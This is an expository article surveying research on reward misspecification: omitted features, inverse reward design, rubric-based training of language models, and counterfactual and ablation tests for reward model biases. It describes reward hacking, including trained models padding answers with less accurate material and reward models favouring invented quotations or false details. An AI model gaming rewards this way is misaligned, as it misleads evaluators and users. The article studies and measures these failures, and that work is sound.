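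A designer who tries to avoid omissions by rewarding everything that seems to help can make the agent behave worse, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows. In its example, an agent waits in a state worth nothing, passes through a second state that loses one point, collects a large reward and returns to the start. Suppose the large reward is 20 points and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each attempt. Completing the cycle then earns about 0.19 points per time step. If the reward model gives the second state one point because it leads to something good, the agent scores highest under that model by staying there forever, which actually loses one point per time step. The paper cites an Atari agent that stayed at the top of a ladder for this reason instead of finishing the level.

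### Protecting attributes that the proxy does not mention

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, minimising impact and regularly updating the proxy. For both, they assume that utility is concave and the constraint is convex, so trade-offs have no sudden reversals.

In impact minimisation, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the designer sets the proxy equal to utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the household example, the robot keeps food at 3 and stops at (7, 3). This is difficult in practice because the set of attributes the robot must avoid affecting is large and unknown. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tries to do this without a list, by adding a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. But if a person is eating, a robot rewarded for keeping tasks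 involving food achievable has an incentive to take the meal away. The paper reports that comparing the robot's behaviour with a baseline policy avoids such interference. The added reward can still protect only things that some future task under consideration would need.

The other remedy is to let the evaluator replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This is useless if the robot might destroy a lot of food for a tiny gain in supplies, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only as much as it must to improve the included ones. They prove that if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small efficient changes that raise the proxy also raise utility.

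At (7, 3), food has a sensitivity of 0.25 and supplies have a sensitivity of 0.125, so the evaluator should change the proxy to food. The robot then moves money from supplies to food until the two sensitivities are equal at (5, 5), where the evaluator should stop it. The robot must change the world slowly enough for the evaluator to react, and must not interfere with the evaluator's ability to change the proxy.

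Combining the two remedies gives a stronger guarantee. At each update, the evaluator names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot holds all the others constant. This converges to the best possible state if the assumptions of both remedies hold.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows every attribute and omits some only because they can communicate just a few at a time. But an evaluator who has not noticed that the food is running out will not know to change the proxy.

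### Features that never came up

A designer may also omit a feature because nothing in the training environment brought it to mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot later encounters lava. If it follows the reward literally, it drives straight through, because Alice gave lava no penalty.

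Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the context of the environment she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment. If w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, M̃ is the training environment and w is a candidate for the true weights, then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

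Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals when the robot follows w̃ in M̃, and P(w) is the robot's prior belief. The constant β reflects how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by rating every behaviour highly.

Training contained no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward Alice might have written, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential term and Z. The robot learns about grass and dirt from the formula, but it stays as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior.

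The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each step loses the robot one point, a direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes six. Under Alice's reward, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −6. If the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, the direct route still has the better average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the worst plausible weights, which gives −14 for the direct route and −6 for the detour. They point out that the same caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

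"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds where 5% of the test map was lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided the lava much more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally. When the indicators were replaced with 50 numerical observations for each square, the robot still did well if the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did considerably worse if the reward used the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot still assumed that the reward was linear in the observations, but the behaviour it had to explain came from planning with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the observations. A more basic limit is that a robot can be cautious about an unfamiliar feature only if its representation preserves some sign that the feature is unfamiliar.

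The prior must also give some probability to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies available to the designer. The robot can therefore consider penalties that Alice had no way of writing, but someone has to supply that larger set of rewards.

Inverse reward design doesn't help when the designer overlooks a feature that was present in training. If lava had covered part of the training map and Alice's reward had sent the robot through it, the method would treat this as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer and left systematic human errors like this to future work.

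### Omissions in a rubric for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in language-model training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

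Such a reward can be too high because the verifier credits an answer with something it does not contain, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured verifier error by having three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

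To study omission, they had the three judges compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger verifier. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The same judges gave both verdicts, so errors by the training verifier cannot explain the reversal. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

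| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics suggest a reason. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics did reward correctness,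 but gave it so little weight that adding material was usually the better way to score.

Factual correctness may have fallen mainly because the trained model's answers are longer and so contain more mistakes. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. The judges were told to tie the correctness rating to the number of errors, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. Patients may well share the judges' priorities, but no patients or doctors rated these comparisons.

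The effect was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where 22.5% of the weight concerned correctness or things to avoid. Without the rubrics, the judges preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts with a clear majority verdict, and the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Yet the model's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 over the same training. Scores based on a physician-written rubric can apparently also improve while judges without the rubric find the responses slightly worse.

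Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. They did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, which would test whether the lack of weight on errors was responsible. They also acknowledge that the judges are language models and may miss the same things the verifiers miss. They compared the judges with medical and science experts only on whether an answer met individual criteria, so no human checked the overall ratings made without rubrics. They did only one training run for each configuration, so the size of the effect might differ in another run. The direction is probably more reliable, since judging without rubrics favoured the original model in all four of their main runs, across both subjects and both verifiers.

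## What does changing one feature at a time show?

In the medical rubric experiment, the trained model's answers became longer, more complete and less accurate at the same time, so the judges' ratings cannot show how much each change mattered. A counterfactual test separates such effects by altering one feature of a response, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the judgement or the score changes.

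A single pair of responses reveals little, because a feature may matter more in some cases than in others. The usual measure is therefore an average:

effect of a feature on the score = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is a response with the feature, y₀ is the same response without it, and E is the average over prompts and responses. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. The same test works on human evaluators, but they give choices rather than numbers, so the tester can record how often they pick y₁. A share of one half means the feature makes no difference to them on average.

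With the coffee robot, exact tests are possible. If someone moves the laptop while the arm repeats the same route, the distance to the laptop changes and nothing else on the list does. (Moving the cup instead might also bring it closer to the person.) After the single training comparison described earlier, the apple had a weight of −0.13, so moving the apple half a metre closer raises the score by 0.065, although the evaluator sees no improvement. Testing both the evaluator and the reward model gives four possible outcomes:

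| | Score changes | Score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator's judgement changes** | Tracked and wanted (distance to the laptop) | Missing (distance to a person, if the model has no input for it) |
| **Evaluator's judgement stays the same** | Spurious (distance to the apple) | Irrelevant to both (colour of the tablecloth) |

A feature in the top left cell can still cause problems if the score changes in the opposite direction to the judgement, or changes by far too much or far too little relative to other features.

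An average effect of zero can also hide effects that appear only in some situations. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The model gave no clear bonus for lists across 512 varied prompts, but a strong one across 64 requests for how-to guides. Features that matter only in combination with others can also look unimportant when changed alone.

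### Why correlations mislead

It takes less work to leave the responses unchanged, label each one for the feature, and compare the average scores of those with and without it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method. But the difference in scores also includes the effect of everything else that tends to accompany the feature.

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers with citations are correct, compared with 50% of its answers without them. A reward model that gives two points for correctness and nothing for citations will score the answers with citations 0.8 points higher on average. A developer might conclude that the model rewards citations and waste effort correcting a bias that does not exist.

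A regression can remove this error if it includes correctness as well. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied the idea to a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains 160,800 pairs of conversations and records which one a person preferred. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

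r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

where each t is 1 if a conversation has the feature and 0 otherwise, each β is the number of points associated with it, and α is a separate baseline for each prompt. The baseline matters because the two conversations in a pair are mostly identical.

Revel and colleagues ran this regression on two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on the same three plus the Anthropic dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 without the Anthropic data and 2.09 with it, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Since both regressions use the same texts and labels, training on the Anthropic data must have changed how the scores relate to harmlessness. But an unlabelled feature that accompanies harmlessness could account for part of the change.

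Errors in the labels can also bias the regression. In the citation example, if the labeller misjudges correctness one time in five, the regression attributes almost 0.6 points to citations. Citations have no effect in this example, but they get credit because they carry information about correctness that the labels missed. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

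In a more direct test, a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrote a random 1% of the dataset in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it switched from agreeing with the human choice to disagreeing were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive in tone, and 12% higher when the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence and coherence had no statistically significant effect. This is better evidence about sentiment than the regression, as long as the rewriting changed little else.

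### When a rewrite changes too much

Changing only one feature of a text is hard, because a language model told to do so will usually change others too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews, it corrected typos without being asked. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite reflects both the corrections and the intended change.

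Their solution is to rewrite twice and ignore the original's score:

1. Take a response that has the feature, such as a review that begins with a vowel.
2. Ask a language model to remove the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to put the feature back into the rewritten text.
4. Subtract the score of the text from step 2 from the score of the text from step 3.
5. For a response that lacks the feature, add it and then remove it, and again subtract the score without the feature from the score with it.
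6. Average the differences over all responses.

One of their reviews shows why this helps. It began with a vowel and had typos in many of its words.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero, which is much more plausible.

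Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature. The second is that the score is the sum of a term u, which covers the parts the rewriter may change by accident, and a term for everything else, including the feature. The scores of the two rewrites then differ by the true effect of the feature plus u(second rewrite) − u(first rewrite). Both values of u come from the same distribution, so their difference averages to zero. With a single rewrite, the error is u(original) − u(rewrite), which does not average to zero if the rewriter tends to tidy the text.

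They tested this on a case where they knew the answer, since a review's first letter should not affect its reward. They inserted typos into reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the estimated effect of beginning with a vowel became increasingly negative under both the naive method and the single rewrite, but stayed near zero under the double rewrite. The correction is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

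The assumption about direction is less likely to hold for many features that developers care about. A rewriter that adds citations makes the answer longer, and one that removes them makes it shorter. Both of the compared texts are rewrites, but they still differ in length, so the estimated effect of citations includes the effect of length. If the other assumption fails, for example because the reward model penalises typos only in enthusiastic reviews, the method measures the effect of enthusiasm in tidy text, which may not match its effect in the original responses. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that they hold in general.

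The second rewrite also helps check for unintended changes. It has the same value of the feature as the original, so any difference between their scores must come from other changes made in rewriting. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a set of chatbot responses twice, changing the sentiment and then changing it back, the distribution of scores shifted noticeably, which is a reason not to rely on single rewrites.

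Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several top-ranked reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" often attributed to reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared the model FsfairX with an NCSOFT model meant to correct FsfairX's biases. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have taught the new model to penalise complexity.

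Optimisation could still make responses longer even if length itself has only a small effect on the score. If the reward model rewards extra detail, a policy can gain that reward only by writing more. The counterfactual test measures what the score responds to, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this carries over to a trained policy.

### From a preset list to an open search

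Someone has to name the feature before running any of these tests. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, verbosity and assertiveness. Given two responses that a reward model has scored, GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to an attribute. It then edits around those words to make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute, and in a separate edit makes the lower-scoring one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. The share of edits that reverse the preference, called the preference flip rate, measures how sensitive the reward model is to each attribute.

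Jiang and colleagues compared three OpenAssistant models this way. On prompts about harmful requests, one model responded most to changes in harmlessness, avoidance of an answer, sensitivity and neutrality, and it ranked attributes differently from the other two. It was also the only one trained on the dataset those prompts came from, so the method found a difference they had reason to expect. But when a user asked about betting on dog fights, the same model scored a refusal higher after an edit made it disrespectful, and also after an edit added incorrect information. Two larger reward models, with eight billion parameters each, also sometimes favoured disrespectful edits.

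A flip rate depends on both the effect of a feature and the original gap between the responses' scores. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by two points reverses the preference if the responses were one point apart, but not if they were three apart. This may help explain why the method found reversals in both directions for 80% of comparisons in one dataset of short answers, but only 33% in a dataset of answers about 800 words long. The method also makes each edit with a single rewrite and doesn't correct for unintended changes.

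A more serious limit is the list itself, since no one would think to include triple spaces between words. Wang and colleagues found that feature by searching. They sampled responses from six open language models and showed them, ordered by score, to another language model, which proposed features that were more common among the higher-scoring responses. Rewriting then tested each proposal. The search kept those that raised the reward model's score the most while making the response worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a language model write variations on them for the next round. The triple spaces emerged over several rounds on prompts about politics:

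| Proposed feature | Average change in score | How often the judge picked the altered response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two proposals were wrong, because errors and repeated words lowered the score. Typography came up in the search only because one sampled response happened to contain a typo. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on their other topics, the reward model favoured them in most conversational topics where users wanted plain text.

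More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, the search found that inserting an invented quotation from an official tended to raise the score. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, the inclusion of specific, plausible but false details. These details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge picked the version containing them only 16% of the time. The invented quotation was one instance of a wider problem, so someone still has to look at the examples and work out what the feature really is.

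The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. Ten candidates had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge in a final test on new prompts. The threshold was strict, and the effect had to appear with at least two of three rewriting models from different companies.

Those rewriters matter because Wang and colleagues, to save money, usually treated the sampled response as the version without the feature, which is the single-rewrite comparison that failed in the typo experiment. They told the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and another language model rated most of the edits as minimal. Using several rewriters protects against one model's tendencies, but not against a tendency they all share. Triple spaces are easier to safeguard, because a few lines of code can insert them without changing any words.

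He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features directly. GPT-4o first wrote sample explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and He, Wu and colleagues tested each explanation in both directions. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Further training taught the smaller model to favour the kinds of explanation that passed both tests.

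Testing both adding and removing a behaviour gives some protection against a rewriter that polishes everything. Polishing raises the score in both cases, so a false explanation passes the test of adding the behaviour but fails the test of removing it. There is less protection when the rewriter's unintended changes depend on the direction, as in one of the paper's examples. The proposed feature was inviting the user to say what kind of wave they meant. To add it, the rewriter replaced an irrelevant sentence about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered the score by only 0.3. Much of the larger change may have come from deleting the irrelevant sentence.

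He and colleagues evaluated their explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. For FsfairX, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% after imitation to 48% after the further training. The share was 36% for GPT-4o without training and 21% for the preset attributes of Jiang and colleagues. For the other two reward models, the best results were 41% and 45%. A change of any size in the right direction counted as a pass, so about 25% of explanations would have passed both tests if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall. The trained explainer did clearly better than that, but most of its explanations still failed.

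Both searches start from differences in the reward model's scores, so they are much better at finding spurious features than missing ones. If the score doesn't depend on a feature, there is no sign of that feature in the ranking of responses. Wang and colleagues found a related limit when they planted artificial biases in a reward model. The language model rarely proposed the right feature if nearly all sampled responses had it or nearly all lacked it. A search for missing features would have to start from the evaluator's judgements and look for changes that matter to the evaluator but don't affect the score.

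### A language model in the evaluator's place

Half of the four-outcome table concerns the evaluator, but these studies rarely use people to measure that half. The double-rewrite experiments tested only the reward models. Wang and colleagues define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score but that Claude picks less than half the time. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned, and they print examples so readers can check. They also removed by hand any candidate biases that did not seem undesirable. Their statistics still show only that the reward model and Claude disagree.

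If Claude, the judge, shares a preference with the reward model that people lack, the search discards the feature and misses the bias. If Claude dislikes something people welcome, the search wrongly reports a bias. One of the 17 candidate features was advice, in replies to people who believe conspiracy theories, to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some users would find this patronising and others kind, and Claude's choices cannot show which reaction is more common.

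There is some evidence that models share preferences that differ from people's. After training, the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured one response in only 27% of all pairs. In those pairs, the labels agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when the reward model had been right both with and without the Anthropic data, but only 34% of the time when it had been wrong both times.

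This could mean that the two models apply a common standard of helpfulness that the human evaluators did not use. It could also mean that the human choices were careless or that the responses were nearly equivalent. Revel and colleagues report that they found many pairs hard to tell apart. Either way, agreement between a reward model and a language-model judge is weak evidence that both match the evaluator.

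He and colleagues used language models at more stages. GPT-5-mini rewrote the responses for the final evaluation and rated the quality of the explanations, while GPT-5.5 selected the features that seemed unrelated to real quality. Human preferences served only as a filter, since a feature could count as a potential bias only if it came from a pair where the reward model contradicted a human preference. This filter is useful, but the person may have preferred the other response for reasons unrelated to the feature. One of the six reported biases is adding precise statements of uncertainty. Such statements are desirable if the numbers are well founded but not if they are invented, so the same label could describe a wanted feature or a spurious one.

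Showing people the same pairs would supply most of the missing evidence, and it is practical for a shortlist. Testing seventeen candidates with 100 pairs each would take 1,700 comparisons, enough to estimate how often people pick the altered version for each candidate to within about ten percentage points. The results would need careful interpretation, because two nearly identical texts draw attention to a difference that an evaluator reading ordinary responses might never notice.

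### Turning the test into training data

Pairs that differ in one feature can also be used to correct a reward model. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o edited human comparisons by inserting a suspected bias, such as padding or prestigious wording, into the response that people had rejected. The researchers kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged that the preferred response was still better and did not have the bias. They trained each reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons, and trained a control copy on the same amount of ordinary comparisons alone. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

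| Reward model | Before | Ordinary comparisons only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted pairs helped in every case, but the ordinary comparisons alone produced at least 60% of each improvement. On JudgeBench, a test of general accuracy, the models trained on targeted pairs gained 1.7 points in one case and lost 1.3 and 0.4 in the other two.

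In these pairs, the inserted feature always appears in the losing response, so each pair pushes the feature's weight down, and nothing in the pair stops the weight from falling below zero. A reward model trained this way may learn to penalise polished language when it should ignore it. Reber and colleagues suspected this kind of overcorrection in the NCSOFT model. The ordinary comparisons in the mix may counteract it, but only if they contain enough good responses with the feature.

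Training on ties is a more direct way to make a reward model ignore a feature. If two responses are equally good, the Bradley-Terry probability should be one half, so training penalises any difference between their scores. If the scores differ by 1, the formula gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a training step shrinks the difference in proportion to the excess of 0.23, whichever response scores higher. The weight on a feature that separates tied responses therefore moves toward zero, whether it starts positive or negative.

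*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines such ties with pairs that differ in a feature that should matter. Its method, CROME, first prompts a language model to list the attributes, such as accuracy or relevance, that determine the quality of an answer to a given question. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version is labeled as preferred. These pairs train the reward model to respond to each attribute separately, even if they usually occur together in the original preference data.

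CROME can create ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Neither one answers the new question, so the label is a tie, but they still differ in length, formatting and tone. Training on many such pairs teaches the reward model to ignore these spurious differences without needing a list of them.

CROME still depends on a language model to identify which attributes matter. If the language model misses one, no pair trains the reward model to respond to it, and the pairs labeled as ties may train the reward model to ignore it. For example, courtesy is welcome in an answer to any question. If a polite answer and a rude one are paired under an unrelated question and labeled a tie, the reward model learns that rudeness makes no difference.

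## What does removing a feature show?

An ablation test removes a feature from the reward model and measures how much worse the model gets. It leaves the behaviour that the evaluator judges unchanged, whereas a counterfactual test changes a feature of that behaviour. If the model gets no worse, the evaluator may still care about the removed feature, because another feature in the data may be standing in for it.

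### Choices in an ablation test

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods of explaining models all work by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a tester has to choose how to remove a feature. The tester can set the feature to zero, shuffle its values between examples, fill in values that the remaining features make likely, or refit, which means training a new model that never receives the feature. Researchers also switch off neurons inside a network or drop criteria from a rubric during training. The tester then has to decide whether to measure the change in a single score, in the error on one example, or in the average error on a dataset.

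These choices can change the result. Suppose an evaluator cares only about correctness and values a correct answer two points above an incorrect one. In the training data, every correct answer has citations and no incorrect answer does. Each comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the evaluator picks the correct answer 88% of the time, and no model can predict the evaluator's picks more accurately than that. The two answers always differ by the same amount in correctness as in citations, so training that starts from zero weights raises both weights equally and ends with one point for each feature.

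| What the tester does | Accuracy | Average training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 0.37 |
| Sets correctness to zero | 88% | 0.43 |
| Shuffles correctness between answers | 79% | 0.48 |
| Fills in correctness from citations | 88% | 0.37 |
| Refits without correctness | 88% | 0.37 |
| Refits without correctness or citations | 50% | 0.69 |

Setting correctness to zero halves the gap between the scores. The model still picks the same answers, but with less confidence, so the penalty rises while the accuracy stays the same. Shuffling also lowers the accuracy, because it creates correct answers without citations and incorrect answers with them. Covert and colleagues would object that the data contain no such answers. They argue that filling in likely values is the only approach consistent with both the original model and the distribution of the data. In this example, though, that approach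 hides that half of the score comes from correctness. Shuffling shows that this model uses correctness, even though refitting shows that a new model could predict the same choices without it.

Removing citations instead gives exactly the same numbers, so no ablation in the table can identify which feature affects the evaluator's choices, but a counterfactual test on the evaluator can. When both answers are correct and one has had its citations deleted, the evaluator picks each half the time. When both answers have citations and only one is correct, it picks the correct one 88% of the time.

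### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, give names to the two ways in which a feature can help prediction. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible predictor worse. In symbols, for some values of the features,

P(Y | Xᵢ, all other features) ≠ P(Y | all other features)

where Y is the label to predict and Xᵢ is the feature. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but would improve the best predictor based on some smaller set of features. Anything else is irrelevant.

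In the example, correctness and citations are both weakly relevant, even though the evaluator cares only about correctness. Correctness would become strongly relevant if citations were not on the list. A feature's relevance in this sense depends on the dataset and on the other features listed. If a designer lists the distance to the laptop in both metres and centimetres, neither version is strongly relevant, however much the evaluator values the laptop.

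Two features can also determine a label together even when neither helps predict it alone. In one of Kohavi and John's examples, the label is true if exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is true, so knowing only one of them does not help. The example also includes X₄, which is always the opposite of X₂, and two features unrelated to the label. X₁ is strongly relevant, while X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because each can replace the other. Of the earlier definitions of relevance that Kohavi and John compare, one counts all five features as relevant and another counts none.

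These definitions concern the best possible predictor, but a real training method may do better without a relevant feature. Suppose the label is true if X₃ is true or if X₁ and X₂ both are, and all eight combinations are equally common. A model that can only check whether all the conditions on a list hold does best by using X₃ alone, which gives the right label in seven of the eight cases. Requiring X₁ as well lowers its accuracy, although all three features are strongly relevant. So if a reward model improves when a developer removes a feature, the cause may be the model's limited form or a shortage of data.

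### What Shapley values add

Removing features one at a time can make a whole group of correlated features look unimportant, as Covert and colleagues point out. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging a feature's contribution over every set of other features that it could join:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here d is the number of features, S runs over all sets that exclude feature i, u(S) is the accuracy of a model that has only the features in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|. In the citation example, adding correctness to an empty model raises accuracy from 50% to 88%, and adding it to a model that already has citations doesn't change accuracy. The average gain from correctness is therefore 19 percentage points. The value for citations is also 19, and the two values add up to the full gain of 38.

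So Shapley values show that something in the pair matters, but they divide the credit equally between the feature the evaluator wants and the one that accompanies it. They also don't distinguish features that can replace each other from features that work only together. If X₁ and X₂ determine a label jointly, accuracy is 50% with either alone and 100% with both, and each gets 25 points. If either one is enough, accuracy is 100% with one or both, and each again gets 25. The accuracies for each set of features distinguish the two cases, so a developer should look at those too. Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes 2ᵈ models if each set needs its own, which is 1,024 for ten features.

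### When either of two safeguards is enough

Counterfactual tests can also miss interchangeable features. Suppose the coffee robot's evaluator cares only about keeping the laptop safe, which takes either a lid on the cup or a route that avoids the laptop. The evaluator deducts 10 points if both safeguards are missing. If the test starts with both in place, removing the lid alone does not change the judgement, and neither does moving the route over the laptop with the lid on. The test reveals the 10-point loss only if it changes both at once.

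An ablation test can detect these features if the data are varied enough. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, the evaluator makes no mistakes, and each comparison is between an unprotected route and one of the others. A model refitted without information about lids does no better than chance when the other route's only safeguard is a lid, which happens in a third of the comparisons, so its accuracy is 83%. Removing clearance from the laptop has the same effect, and removing both features lowers accuracy to 50%. But if every training route has at least one safeguard, the evaluator has no reason to prefer any route, and removing both features does not lower accuracy.

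Starting the counterfactual test from an unprotected route also solves the problem, since adding either safeguard then gains 10 points. Testers should therefore vary the starting point, and change two features together when they suspect one can replace the other. Testing every pair is feasible for a short list of features, since 20 features make 190 pairs.

### Lost accuracy and regret

Accuracy on comparisons is only one measure of the damage that removing a feature does. Another is regret, the value lost by the evaluator's own standard when a policy is optimised for the wrong reward:

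regret = J*(best policy) − J*(policy optimised for the reward model)

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question correctly without citations, or incorrectly with invented ones. The reward model refitted without the correctness feature gives two points for citations and no points for anything else, so a chatbot optimised against it gives the incorrect answer. Its regret, the shortfall in expected true reward (J*), is 2. The model refitted without the citation feature gives two points for correctness, and the regret is zero. Both models predicted the evaluator's choices in the original data equally well.

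Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

A simplified case with a finite number of behaviours shows how both results can hold. If the average error is ε and every behaviour makes up at least a share q of the data, no behaviour can have an error above ε/q. As with the earlier bound for scores that are close everywhere, the regret is at most twice the largest error, so it is at most 2ε/q. Reducing ε while q stays fixed can make this bound as low as one likes, but if ε is fixed and q is small enough, the bound is too large to be useful.

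For example, suppose ordinary answers are worth 0 and score 0, but one answer in a thousand is harmful and is worth −10 but scores +1. The average error is 0.011 points, and only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a harmful answer. A policy that maximises the score gives only harmful answers, so its regret is 10. A feature that identified these answers would look unnecessary in an accuracy ablation, because it would rarely matter on the test data.

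The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy helps here only up to a point. With β equal to 1 and a reference policy that matches the data, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to only 0.27%. If the reward model instead scores harmful answers at +10, their share rises to 96%, though the average error is still only 0.02. Fluri and colleagues give a general proof that this kind of regularisation does not remove the problem.

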